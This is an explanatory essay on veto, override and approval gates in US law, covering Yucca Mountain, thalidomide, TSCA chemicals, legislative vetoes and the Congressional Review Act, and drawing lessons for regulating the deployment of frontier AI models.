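# Veto and override gates on the deployment of powerful AI systems

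## How a gate with a veto and an override works

A veto gate is a legal rule that lets a risky project or product go ahead after a waiting period unless a designated body objects. Many also include an override, which lets another body set the objection aside. Legislators have applied such rules to medicines, chemicals, ports and nuclear waste sites, and since 2023 researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed them for the most capable AI systems.

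For example, in April 2002 Governor Kenny Guinn of Nevada objected to President George W. Bush's choice of Yucca Mountain as the country's burial site for spent reactor fuel. The House voted in May to overrule him, and the Senate did the same on 9 July by 60 votes to 39, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed* (2002).

### The parts of a gate

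Guinn and Congress followed rules set by the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The rules are a good example because the drafters answered nearly every question that comes up in designing a gate, though some of their answers are odd.

Someone must first make a proposal. In the amended text (Department of Energy, 2023), the Energy Secretary studies a site and recommends it to the President, who decides whether to recommend it to Congress. If the President does, the state has 60 days from that recommendation to object.

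Sixty days is very little time to judge whether a repository will hold for thousands of years, so the law lets the state start early. Federal grants pay for the state's own monitoring and testing while the site is still under study. The governor or legislature can also send written questions to the Secretary, who has 30 days to reply. If the Secretary doesn't reply, they can complain to the President, and if they still have no answer after another 30 days, the Secretary must suspend all repository work in the state until they get one.

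The standstill period, during which the deployment may not begin, lasts those 60 days if nobody objects. An objection extends it by giving Congress 90 days "of continuous session" to respond. The count excludes recesses longer than three days and restarts if Congress ends its annual session before the 90 days are up. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* (2002) estimated that the 90 days that began on 8 April 2002 would end around 4 September, 149 calendar days later.

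The right to object belongs to the host community, which here is the state, or the governing body of an Indian tribe if the site is on its reservation. Because of a drafting slip, one section has the governor "or" the legislature filing the objection, and another has the governor "and" the legislature. The difference would matter a good deal in a state where the two disagreed.

The objector must attach a statement of reasons, but the reasons don't have to come from a set list or convince anyone. In his ten-page statement, Guinn complained of "bad science, bad law and bad public policy", according to ENR's *Nevada Governor Vetoes Yucca Mountain Nuclear Site Selection*. Other designers prefer a closed list of grounds. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a veto over the transfer of AI research to military users, with a right of appeal. A committee could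 use the veto only when a case crosses a threshold fixed in advance, such as credible military integration or a violation of international law. A closed list makes a veto harder to abuse and gives the proposer specific grounds to contest, but it rules out a veto based on a danger that nobody thought to list.

Inaction favours the project at the first stage of the gate and the objector at the second. If the state does not object within 60 days, the choice of site takes effect. If the state objects and Congress does not act within its 90 days, the site is rejected.

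To override the veto, Congress must pass a joint resolution by an ordinary majority in both chambers and send it to the President to sign. The signature is usually easy to get, because the President proposed the site. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers but does not go to the President, as Goldberg explains in *The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (1986). *Public Law 107-200* (2002), the joint resolution that overruled Guinn, is one sentence long.

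The drafters wrote special rules to help the resolution reach a vote. In the Senate, a committee chair, or a senator the chair picks, must introduce it by the next day of session, and the committee loses control of it after 60 days. Any senator can then call it up, and debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. The House rules are looser, because the Speaker chooses whether to recognise a member who wants to call up the resolution. A Speaker could in effect preserve the state's veto alone, since, as the Congressional Research Service noted, declining to recognise the member could keep the resolution off the floor.

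Speed can also make a decision harder to assess. In remarks that AIP printed, Senator Russ Feingold complained in 2002 that the short time frame had made it "extremely difficult" to work out what the resolution would mean for his constituents.

Finally, the Act lets the federal courts of appeals review final decisions by the Secretary, the President and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities. But when Nevada sued, the D.C. Circuit held in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) that it could not review the steps by which the President and the Energy Department had chosen the site, because Congress had since approved the site by law. The court did give Nevada a partial win by striking down a safety standard for the repository. Still, a legislature that overrides a veto may also shield the original proposal from the courts, and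 people who design overrides do not always seem to notice this.

### Final vetoes, overridable vetoes and the power of doing nothing

A final veto stands for as long as the objector wants, but others can defeat an overridable one if they have the votes. The difference is smaller than it looks, at least when the veto comes from an ordinary statute. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress could always pass a new law ordering construction at a site. It could do so even if the Act had called the state's veto final. An override clause mostly adds speed, through a deadline, a cap on debate and a reserved place on the calendar.

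A veto that Congress can overrule helps a state mainly by changing who has to act. Before 1982, a state that disliked a federal waste site could file comments, give evidence in licensing hearings, go to court or lobby Congress, according to a staff memo in the Congressional Record (1982). With the veto, the state only has to file one document, and the federal side then needs a majority in each house of Congress before a deadline. Guinn told reporters, including UPI (2002), that his objection forced Congress to deal with nuclear waste in open debate.

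Some members of Congress thought even this was too much. Representative Marjorie Holt of Maryland argued that atomic energy was a programme of national significance, that federal regulators already protected health and safety, and that no state should hold a "veto or quasi-veto" over it. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York called strong state rights crucial to the programme's success. He recalled that the government had once declared a Kansas salt formation ideal for waste, then found that it leaked. Both were guessing to some extent, since no state had yet used such a veto over a repository, and none would try to for twenty years.

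The sharper fight in 1982 was over what should happen if Congress did nothing. On 2 December the House voted 213 to 179 for an amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record, that would have made a state's veto lapse at the end of the 90 days unless one chamber voted to uphold it. The Senate had voted the same way earlier that year, by 52 to 40 according to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Negotiators nevertheless dropped the clause when they merged the two bills, and the group's scorecard, *Role of States in Nuclear Waste Siting Decisions* (1982), credits Senator William Proxmire with getting it removed.

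If both chambers voted every time, the two rules would give nearly the same result, because under either one the state would keep its veto if a majority in one chamber sided with it. The results differ when there is no vote, perhaps because a crisis has taken up the available time or because party leaders would rather not make their members choose. The veto then stands under the rule that Congress enacted, which requires both chambers to vote to override it, but fails under the rule that the House wanted, which requires one chamber to vote to uphold it. Letting inaction override a veto is a serious weakness in a rule about hazardous facilities, because no one has to defend the override.

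### One product under four arrangements

Lawmakers who want a check on a risky product have at least three alternatives to a veto gate. They can require an approval licence, which makes the product unlawful until an official approves it. They can set up an advisory review, in which officials examine the product and publish their opinion but cannot block it. Or they can allow the product to go on sale and let officials issue a withdrawal order afterwards.

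Suppose a company called Marlow has developed Tarnex, a wood preservative for garden fences, and plans to start selling it on 1 March. Where the law requires a review before sale, Marlow instead sends its test results to the safety agency that day, and the agency has 60 days to review them. The results show signs of liver damage in some rats. A toxicologist who opened the file would spot this by 10 April, but the agency is short of staff and may never open it.

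| Arrangement | The agency never opens the file | The toxicologist's finding leads the agency to act on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Veto gate | Marlow may sell from 30 April | No sale, unless a minister or legislature overrides the objection |
| Approval licence | No sale, however long the file sits | No sale until Marlow brings better evidence or wins an appeal |
| Advisory review | Marlow may sell from 30 April | Marlow may still sell from 30 April, with an official warning on the public record |
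| Withdrawal order | Marlow has been selling since 1 March | Shops must clear their shelves, but the tins already sold are in people's sheds |

The veto gate and the approval licence differ most when nobody reviews the file. An agency with enough staff to study every product in time would stop the same ones under either system. If the agency has a backlog, the licence delays harmless preservatives along with harmful ones, while the veto gate lets both through. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm the rare dangerous product would do and whether anyone could undo it later.

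Deadlines also change how officials behave. An official who has read only half the file by day 58 can let Tarnex go ahead or object to buy time. If she objects whenever she is unsure, Marlow in practice needs something close to a licence. If she holds back because she worries about annoying the industry or being overruled by a minister, the gate becomes more like an advisory review.

Advisory reviews are cheap and quick to set up, and a published warning can do some good, since shops may refuse to stock Tarnex and injured customers may use the warning in court. Sahoo and colleagues think that most AI ethics review is advisory and that it fails for a structural reason, which is that responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame another. In their formula, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of n actors is α^(n−1)/n, where α is the probability that each actor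 coordinates with the rest. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13 percent. They set it at 100 percent for a chain with a binding veto.

The second figure is a generous assumption that the model does not test. Nevada had a formal veto, backed by money and staff, and the veto lasted fifteen weeks. The paper is more persuasive on the narrower point that a reviewer who cannot stop anything may end up making the decision to go ahead look more legitimate.

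The one advantage of a withdrawal order over the others is that officials act on evidence from use. Tests on rats are a poor guide to effects on people, and some harms appear only after thousands of customers have used the product. But those customers have then been the test subjects, and the order is only as effective as the officials' ability to find the product again.

Real laws mix these arrangements. When Congress overruled Guinn, the Energy Department won only the right to apply for a construction licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could take up to four years to decide on it. While Congress was considering the override, it could also ask the Commission for comments on the state's objection, which added a small advisory review inside the veto gate. Stacking gates is probably often safer than relying on one, but it can also weaken the earlier gate, because people there can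 tell themselves that someone at a later gate will catch the problem. Senator Jeff Bingaman, who chaired the committee that handled the resolution, admitted in the debate that critics had raised questions nobody had adequately answered, and argued that many of them were best left to the Commission.

### What counts as deployment for an AI model

Tarnex reaches the public when its tins reach the shops. An AI model reaches the public on several different days, so a drafter has to choose which of them the gate applies to.

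The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Bills define them by the computing power used to train them, by how much the developer spent or by how much it earns. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer normally begins with internal use, when only its own staff use the model. It may then sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests to the model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off one customer or all of them. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

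A gate that covers only public launch doesn't restrict internal use, even though a model that can break into other people's computers can do so from the developer's own offices. An order to withdraw a model works fairly well when the developer hosts it, because the developer can switch it off. After an open-weight release, the order applies only to the original publisher, but other people already have copies and can make more.

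Nearly all experience with vetoes and overrides comes from things that stay in place, such as mountains and harbours, or that someone has to manufacture, such as drugs. That experience can help show when a gate stops a dangerous deployment, how much delay it causes, and how many harmless projects are lost. A separate question, perhaps the most important one for AI, is whether any of it applies to a product that its users can copy.

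## Medicines and chemicals that could be sold unless an official objected, 1938 to today

From 1938 to 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did nothing for 60 days. Since 1962, new drugs have needed the agency's approval. Congress made a similar change for industrial chemicals in 2016.

### The sixty-day rule

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, months after a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people. The Act barred any new drug from interstate trade until an application for it took effect. The maker had to submit full reports of its safety tests, the formula, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label, but did not have to show that the drug worked.

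The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed or refused it. If they needed longer to study it, they could delay it until as late as 180 days after filing. To refuse it, they had to offer the company a hearing and find one of four faults: inadequate tests, results that failed to show the drug was safe, poor manufacturing controls, or too little information to judge. The company could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

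If officials did not object within sixty days, the drug could be sold and the burden of proof moved from the company to the government. Before the deadline, officials could refuse a drug simply because they did not know enough about it. Afterwards, they could suspend it only if they held another hearing and found that new evidence showed it to be unsafe or that the application contained a false statement.

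Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who joined the FDA in August 1960, described working under this rule in a memoir the agency has published. Reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day after each application arrived, because everyone feared that one would go through while somebody was "asleep at the switch", as she understood had happened once. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, and several of them worked half-time.

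### How Kelsey held back thalidomide

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been on the West German market since 1957, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018). Germans could buy it without a prescription. Frances Kelsey's supervisors at the agency gave her the application because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

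Kelsey read the clinical reports, Lee Geismar the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal studies, and all three found gaps. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, most of which struck Kelsey as testimonials. Oyama thought the animal results looked good but raised a question about absorption. Animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their survival on large doses was a poor guide to its effects in people.

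On 10 November, the 59th day, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that its application was incomplete. The letter restarted the 60-day period without approving or refusing the drug. One speaker in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* calls this a loophole. The Act provides for postponement and refusal, but the agency seems to have devised the restart itself. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and the period restarted several times, as the FDA historian John Swann explained in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

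Without that letter, Merrell could have begun selling thalidomide in mid-November 1960. The first warning of harm to reach Kelsey was published on 31 December, when the British Medical Journal printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for some time. The post was slow, and she did not read it until late January or February. She therefore knew of no injury when she first objected. Her reason was that the evidence of safety was poor, which was sufficient only before the deadline.

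The nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if taking the pills for a few months could injure an adult, exposure for up to nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to print a warning on the label but would not run a new study. Its contact man, Joseph Murray, kept pressing for a decision, partly because sedatives sold best at Christmas. In September 1961 the company held a conference with its own investigators, who thought the FDA was being obstructive. They stopped criticizing the agency when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data.

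On 30 November Murray told the agency that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. The FDA had kept the drug off the market for almost eighteen months without formally refusing it.

The FDA's objections had not kept thalidomide out of the country. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies supplied to experts for research, and Merrell had used the exemption to give thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. It told some of them to expect the drug on sale soon and not to worry much about keeping records. The FDA thought that only thirty or forty doctors had it. In December 1961 Merrell sent its warning to a shorter list of doctors. The FDA did not get the full list until late April 1962, and the recall took until July.

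Kelsey recalled about seventeen affected births in the United States, compared with thousands in the countries where the drug had been sold. In roughly half of the American cases, the mother had got the drug overseas. Kelsey did not think the count was complete, because it left out stillbirths and miscarriages, and because many patients never knew what they had taken.

### Approval becomes compulsory

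Congress had been arguing over drug law for five or six years, but Kelsey remembered the fight fading once the press reported how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, passed that October, made it illegal to sell a new drug without an approval in effect. The FDA now had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing, and if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

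The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked, with "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Officials no longer had to prove that an approved drug was dangerous before withdrawing it. They could act if new evidence meant that the drug had not been shown to be safe. In an emergency, the cabinet secretary responsible could suspend a drug immediately and hold the hearing later, but had to make that decision personally.

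The U.S. Congress let older drugs stay on the market through a transition clause that treated applications already in effect as approved, including any that had taken effect because nobody had read them in time.

The old rule had stopped thalidomide, so the drug is an odd argument for changing the default. But that result depended heavily on one reviewer, Kelsey, having time to read the file. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A half-time reviewer with a backlog might have missed day 60, and Merrell could have started selling to pregnant women immediately. Under the 1962 rule, Merrell would have had to keep waiting for approval, so the same lapse would have cost it only some sales.

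### New chemicals, before and after 2016

Congress kept the older default for industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making or importing a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency took no action.

Under that law the agency made a formal finding about risk on only about 20 percent of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80 percent from further review and let those chemicals go to market. Someone had presumably looked at each chemical before dropping it, and many were probably harmless, but the agency did not have to make a finding that they were.

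Amendments that took effect on 22 June 2016 require a finding on every notice before the company can start, which the EPA says multiplied its workload about fivefold. It completed 2,267 cases between then and 1 April 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Blocked, or blocked until the company supplied more data | 23 | 1% |
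| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A federal appeals court threw out nine of the 23 refusals in March 2024, so even that count is too high. Under the stricter default, the EPA mostly set conditions on how a company could make or use the chemical. Under the old law, it restricted at most about a fifth of new chemicals, since it made findings on no more than that.

The EPA's strictness also varied greatly under the same statute. Of the notices it completed, it allowed 267 of 402 without restrictions in fiscal 2019, but only 20 of 145 in fiscal 2023. Companies may have submitted riskier chemicals in the later year, but a change in how officials judged risk seems at least as likely. A rule that determines what happens when officials don't review a notice still leaves them wide discretion over the notices they do review.

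The EPA has not kept up with its 90-day deadline, which it can extend by up to 90 days for good reason. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day mark and 307 had been under review for over a year (*The TSCA Backlog*, 2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond put the backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January, but its figure seems to include requests for exemptions (*TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, counted 135 completed cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before.

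Companies cause some of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending on 1 April 2025, 136 still needed information or a signed order from the company.

### What silence does when reviewers are short of time

A small calculation helps separate the effect of the default from the effect of staffing. Suppose an agency receives 20 submissions a year, of which 2 are dangerous. Its staff review 60 percent of them before the deadline. They can't tell in advance which submissions are dangerous, so they are as likely to review a dangerous one as a harmless one. When they review a dangerous submission, they catch the problem 80 percent of the time, and they never block a harmless one.

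If a product can be sold unless an official objects, officials stop a dangerous one only when they both review it and spot the danger. The probability that they do both is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the product is sold with probability 0.52. With two dangerous products a year, an average of 1.04 are sold.

If a product cannot be sold until the agency approves it, a dangerous one reaches the market only when the agency reviews it and misses the problem. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for each dangerous product, or 0.24 products a year. But the agency also holds up the 40 percent of harmless products it does not review, or 7.2 of the 18 each year.

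| Share reviewed in time | Dangerous products released if silence means go | Dangerous products released if silence means stop | Harmless products held up if silence means stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.52 | 0.12 | 12.6 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

At 60 percent, changing the default keeps 0.8 dangerous products off the market and delays 7.2 harmless ones, or nine delays for each dangerous product blocked. The ratio is also nine to one at 30 and 90 percent, because it depends only on the mix of products that companies submit. More staff would reduce both numbers but not the ratio. The choice of default therefore depends on whether one dangerous release does more damage than nine delays. It plainly does for a drug like thalidomide, but perhaps not for a solvent that gives a few factory workers a rash.

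The table also shows that an agency can look safe by being slow. When silence means stop, fewer dangerous products get out at 30 percent than at 100 percent, because reviewers sometimes approve a dangerous product, while products with unread files stay off the market. But this agency's backlog grows by eight files a year unless it hires people, and a fifth of the dangerous products in it will get through when someone finally reads their files. Drafters of AI rules face the same choice in proposals for an FDA-style regime and in the deadline rule that OpenAI put forward in 2026.

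### The case for leaving the default alone

The American Chemistry Council objects to the 2016 law because the harmless products in the last column are valuable. Its examples include chemicals for making computer chips, batteries and medical devices. It argues that companies invest in factories expecting the EPA to decide on time, and that when the agency doesn't, they move research and production to countries with more reliable timetables.

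As evidence, the council points to a sharp fall in submissions after 2016. The EPA's figures also show a fall, from 450 notices in fiscal 2017 to 192 in fiscal 2024. But the council places the steepest decline in fiscal 2017, while in the EPA's table the number halves later, from 413 in 2018 to 202 in 2019. (The table doesn't show how much submissions changed in 2017, because its 2016 figure leaves out cases that the agency finished before the law changed.) Delay may well have put companies off, but so may fees or the prospect of restrictions on chemicals that would once have had none. A count of submissions doesn't show how much each contributed, or how useful the missing chemicals would have been.

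Critics of the 1962 drug law said it caused a "drug lag," in which new medicines reached patients in Britain and other countries before they reached Americans. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Such losses are easy to overlook because a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug does not appear in any register of side effects. But the law both changed the default, so that a drug could not be sold until officials approved it, and made companies prove that their drugs worked, which takes longer and costs more than showing safety. A fall in new drugs after 1962 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the default alone.

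A better objection, in some ways, is that real officials don't pick files at random. If the staff in the example could spot the two suspicious submissions and read those first, only 0.4 dangerous products a year would reach the market under a rule that allowed sales unless an official objected, and nobody else would have to wait. The EPA's old habit of dropping most chemicals from review early was a rough version of this. The approach depends on officials recognising danger from a quick look, but the FDA's managers, who also sorted their files, put thalidomide among the easy ones.

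Defenders of the stricter default can also reply that a company can still sell a delayed product next year, but no one can undo a birth defect. This argument is strong for a new sleeping pill, since patients already had others, but much weaker for the first treatment for a fatal disease, since patients who would have benefited may die before it is approved.

Both camps have reason to want more reviewers. The council blames the backlog partly on funding, and it warned that the EPA's power to charge companies fees for reviews would expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap budget law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended that power, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. TSCA itself is still in dispute, and in August a group of over 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it,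 according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

### Why drug trials can still start after thirty days

American drug law still lets a company proceed unless the FDA objects at one stage, when the company wants to test a new drug on people. The company files an investigational new drug application (IND), which takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that a hold can delay a trial that has not started or suspend one that has.

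In fiscal 2013 the agency's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the 30 days. More than half of those 125 became active within a year. In a later case, the FDA stopped work on Astellas's gene therapy for Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder, in June 2022 and let it resume the following January, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

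Companies have complained that holds are too easy to impose. When the FDA rewrote its trial rules in 1987, one commenter wanted 48 hours' warning before a safety hold. Another wanted holds to wait until the company had used up its appeals, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The agency rejected both requests, arguing in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers who have only 30 days need a fast, informal way to object. It allows itself up to 30 days after a hold to send its reasons in writing. This is a sensible arrangement for a veto gate. If a project can start without permission, the objector should be able to stop it without a long procedure and explain in full afterwards.

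For Phase 1, the earliest trials, the agency narrowed its review to participants' safety. It accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead, because it did not want to obstruct early research. In later phases, it can also hold a study whose design is clearly too poor to answer its question.

This default is tolerable mainly because a trial exposes far fewer people than selling the drug would, and someone monitors them. The company may ship the drug only to investigators named in the application. The 1962 amendments let the government require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on. Investigators must also obtain consent, although the 1962 text let them skip it where they judged it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. An ethics committee also reviews the study. If the FDA misses a danger in those 30 days, the company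 still needs approval before it can sell the drug.

These safeguards address the thalidomide problem. A hold can stop a trial quickly only if the company knows where the drug is, and Merrell's supposed trial had involved over a thousand doctors, many of whom kept poor records or none. The safeguards did not work perfectly at first. Kelsey recalled in her FDA memoir that companies later distributed another experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, just as widely, and that the agency again learned who had received it only afterwards.

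## Legislatures as the objecting body, and the Supreme Court ruling of 1983

At the FDA and the EPA, officials who reviewed products professionally could object to them. Congress has often kept the power to object for itself, through the legislative veto. Congress passes a law that lets the President or an agency make a certain kind of decision, but reserves the right to cancel particular decisions afterwards. For about fifty years, many of these laws let a single chamber cancel a decision. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1983, and the procedures Congress has used since then rarely block anything a sitting President wants.

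### Fifty years of legislative vetoes

The legislative veto began as a bargain between President Herbert Hoover and Congress. In 1929 Hoover asked for the power to reorganise the government and suggested that Congress keep a right to revise his plans within a limited time. Congress agreed in 1932. According to Justice Byron White's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Presidents submitted 115 reorganisation plans under that law and its successors, and Congress blocked 23. By 1975 Congress had put 295 legislative veto procedures into 196 statutes. Presidents complained about some of them but usually accepted them, because otherwise they would often have got no new power at all.

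Congress tried several arrangements for reviewing deportation cases. In the 1930s a person facing deportation on harsh terms might need a private Act of Congress to stay. A compromise in 1940 let the Attorney General suspend a deportation, which was then cancelled unless both chambers objected. In 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve before anyone could stay. A year later the House Judiciary Committee reported that this was "not workable" and would eventually interfere with the House's other work. In 1952 Congress went back to letting suspensions stand unless Congress objected, and in many cases one chamber's objection was enough.

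### Jagdish Chadha's case

Jagdish Chadha, who came from Kenya and held a British passport, stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in June 1972. Two years later an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived there for over seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. Congress received a report on the case and had until the end of its 1975 session to object.

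The House nearly missed its deadline, the end of the session on 19 December 1975. On 12 December Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against six people, including Chadha, out of the 340 whose cases his committee had reviewed. The House passed it four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed text for members. Eilberg explained only that the committee felt the six had not met the legal requirements, particularly on hardship.

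Seven of the nine justices sided with Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of them, concluded that the House had been legislating, because its vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the Attorney General to deport Chadha only by passing a law. The Constitution requires a law to pass both chambers (bicameralism) and go to the President for signature or veto (presentment). It also lists a few things that one chamber may do alone, such as the Senate's confirmation of appointments. Cancelling an executive decision is not among them. Burger accepted that the veto was convenient but held that this did not make it constitutional.

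The Court struck down the veto clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Congress had delegated a power on the condition that it could reverse individual decisions, and the executive now held that power without the condition. If a new AI law includes a legally doubtful veto clause, a court may likewise remove the clause and leave the power in place, unless the law clearly provides that the power ends if the clause is struck down.

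Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted as a court by ruling on whether six named people met a legal test, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. No other justice joined his opinion, but his concern applies rather well to products. Legislators voting on one company's drug or AI model would also be judging a named party, and they could do so without reading the file.

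White objected that the majority had doomed nearly 200 statutory provisions. He thought Congress would now have to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over power with no check on its use. He also found the ruling inconsistent, because the Court had long allowed agencies to make binding rules without a vote in Congress, and had even let farmers veto marketing orders, yet it would not let Congress keep a veto. He also argued that Chadha's status could change only if the executive, the House and the Senate all agreed, which was roughly what the Constitution required. This describes well how the veto worked in practice, but it counts a chamber as agreeing even if it never looked at the case.

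### Counting votes with and without the President

Congress replaced many of the old legislative vetoes with joint resolutions of disapproval, which satisfy the Court because they pass both chambers and go to the President. But the President has usually made or backed the decision that Congress wants to cancel, and can veto the resolution. Overriding that veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The votes of 34 senators are therefore enough to sustain the veto, even if the whole House opposes the President.

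Congress can instead provide that a decision lapses unless both chambers pass a joint resolution of approval. The President will readily sign such a resolution, so it needs only simple majorities, and a majority in either chamber can block the decision by voting against it. This rule lawfully gives each chamber nearly the same power it lost in 1983. Congress used an approval resolution for Yucca Mountain, but only after Nevada had objected.

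The table applies four rules to two real disputes over arms sales. The second column assumes that everyone votes. The table also assumes that the vice president breaks a Senate tie in the President's favour.

| Rule | Votes needed to cancel a decision that the President supports | Radar planes for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | Arms for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by one chamber | 51 senators or 218 representatives | Blocked | Blocked |
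| Disapproval by both chambers, without the President | 51 senators and 218 representatives | Goes ahead (the rule then in force) | Blocked |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | 67 senators and 290 representatives | Goes ahead | Goes ahead (the rule then in force) |
| Joint resolution of approval | 51 senators or 218 representatives voting no | Blocked | Blocked |

Members might have voted differently under another rule, because voting against a sale is easier when a veto will let it go ahead anyway.

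### Fifty years of objections to arms sales

Congress gave itself a veto over large arms sales in 1974. The President had to notify Congress of any offer worth $25 million or more, and could not proceed if both chambers objected within 20 days. Congress extended the period to 30 days in 1976. In 1986, because of the Chadha ruling, it began to require a joint resolution to block a sale. The notice period for sales to NATO members and a few other allies is now 15 days, according to Kerr's *Arms Sales* (2024).

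The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 172 resolutions of the older kind and 102 joint resolutions. Neither kind has ever blocked a sale. The older kind came closest in 1981, when President Ronald Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia AWACS radar planes. The House objected by 301 to 111, but the Senate backed Reagan by 52 to 48. In 1985 a joint resolution on arms for Jordan became law and led Reagan to postpone the sale, so these measures can delay a sale when a President is willing to bargain.

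In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, which let it skip the waiting period for 22 arms sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers passed three resolutions of disapproval. President Trump vetoed all three in July, and the Senate failed to override him, with at most 46 senators voting to override any of the vetoes. This showed two weaknesses in the procedure: the executive could cancel the waiting period by declaring an emergency, and a majority in both chambers could not restore it.

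Members of Congress still try to block arms sales. In April 2026, the White House issued a Statement of Administration Policy on two resolutions against sales to Israel. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes that Congress switch to joint resolutions of approval for arms exports. This would be a real check, but it would require many votes. Limiting the requirement to the largest or most contentious sales seems easier to defend, given what happened with deportations in 1948.

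### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 extended the joint resolution of disapproval to federal regulations in general. For a limited period after an agency submits a rule, the Senate can pass a disapproval by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, according to the American Action Forum. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void. The agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form" unless a later law allows it, and courts may not review actions taken under the Act (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*).

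By Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, 42 disapprovals had become law by 11 December 2025. (Hart-Curran puts all sixteen from the first Trump term in 2017, but he signed the last of them in May 2018.)

| Year | Disapprovals that became law | Signed by | Source of the cancelled rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Bush | Clinton administration |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | 14 from the Obama administration, 1 from a consumer finance bureau still under an Obama appointee |
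| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Obama administration |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | First Trump administration |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden administration |
| 2026 | At least 1 | Trump | Biden administration |

No disapproval became law in any other year from 1996 to 2025. The 2026 entry is a resolution that reversed a moratorium on mining in part of Minnesota. LegiList records it as law from 27 April.

Every successful disapproval came after the White House had changed hands. Presidents vetoed another 17 over the same years (five under Obama, one under Trump and eleven under Biden), and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. The Act works well for a new President and a friendly Congress repealing the last administration's rules, but it has not yet stopped a President from doing what he wanted. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms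 for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that the Act may take on a different role. Democrats will be able to pass disapprovals of Trump's rules, but he will probably veto many of them.

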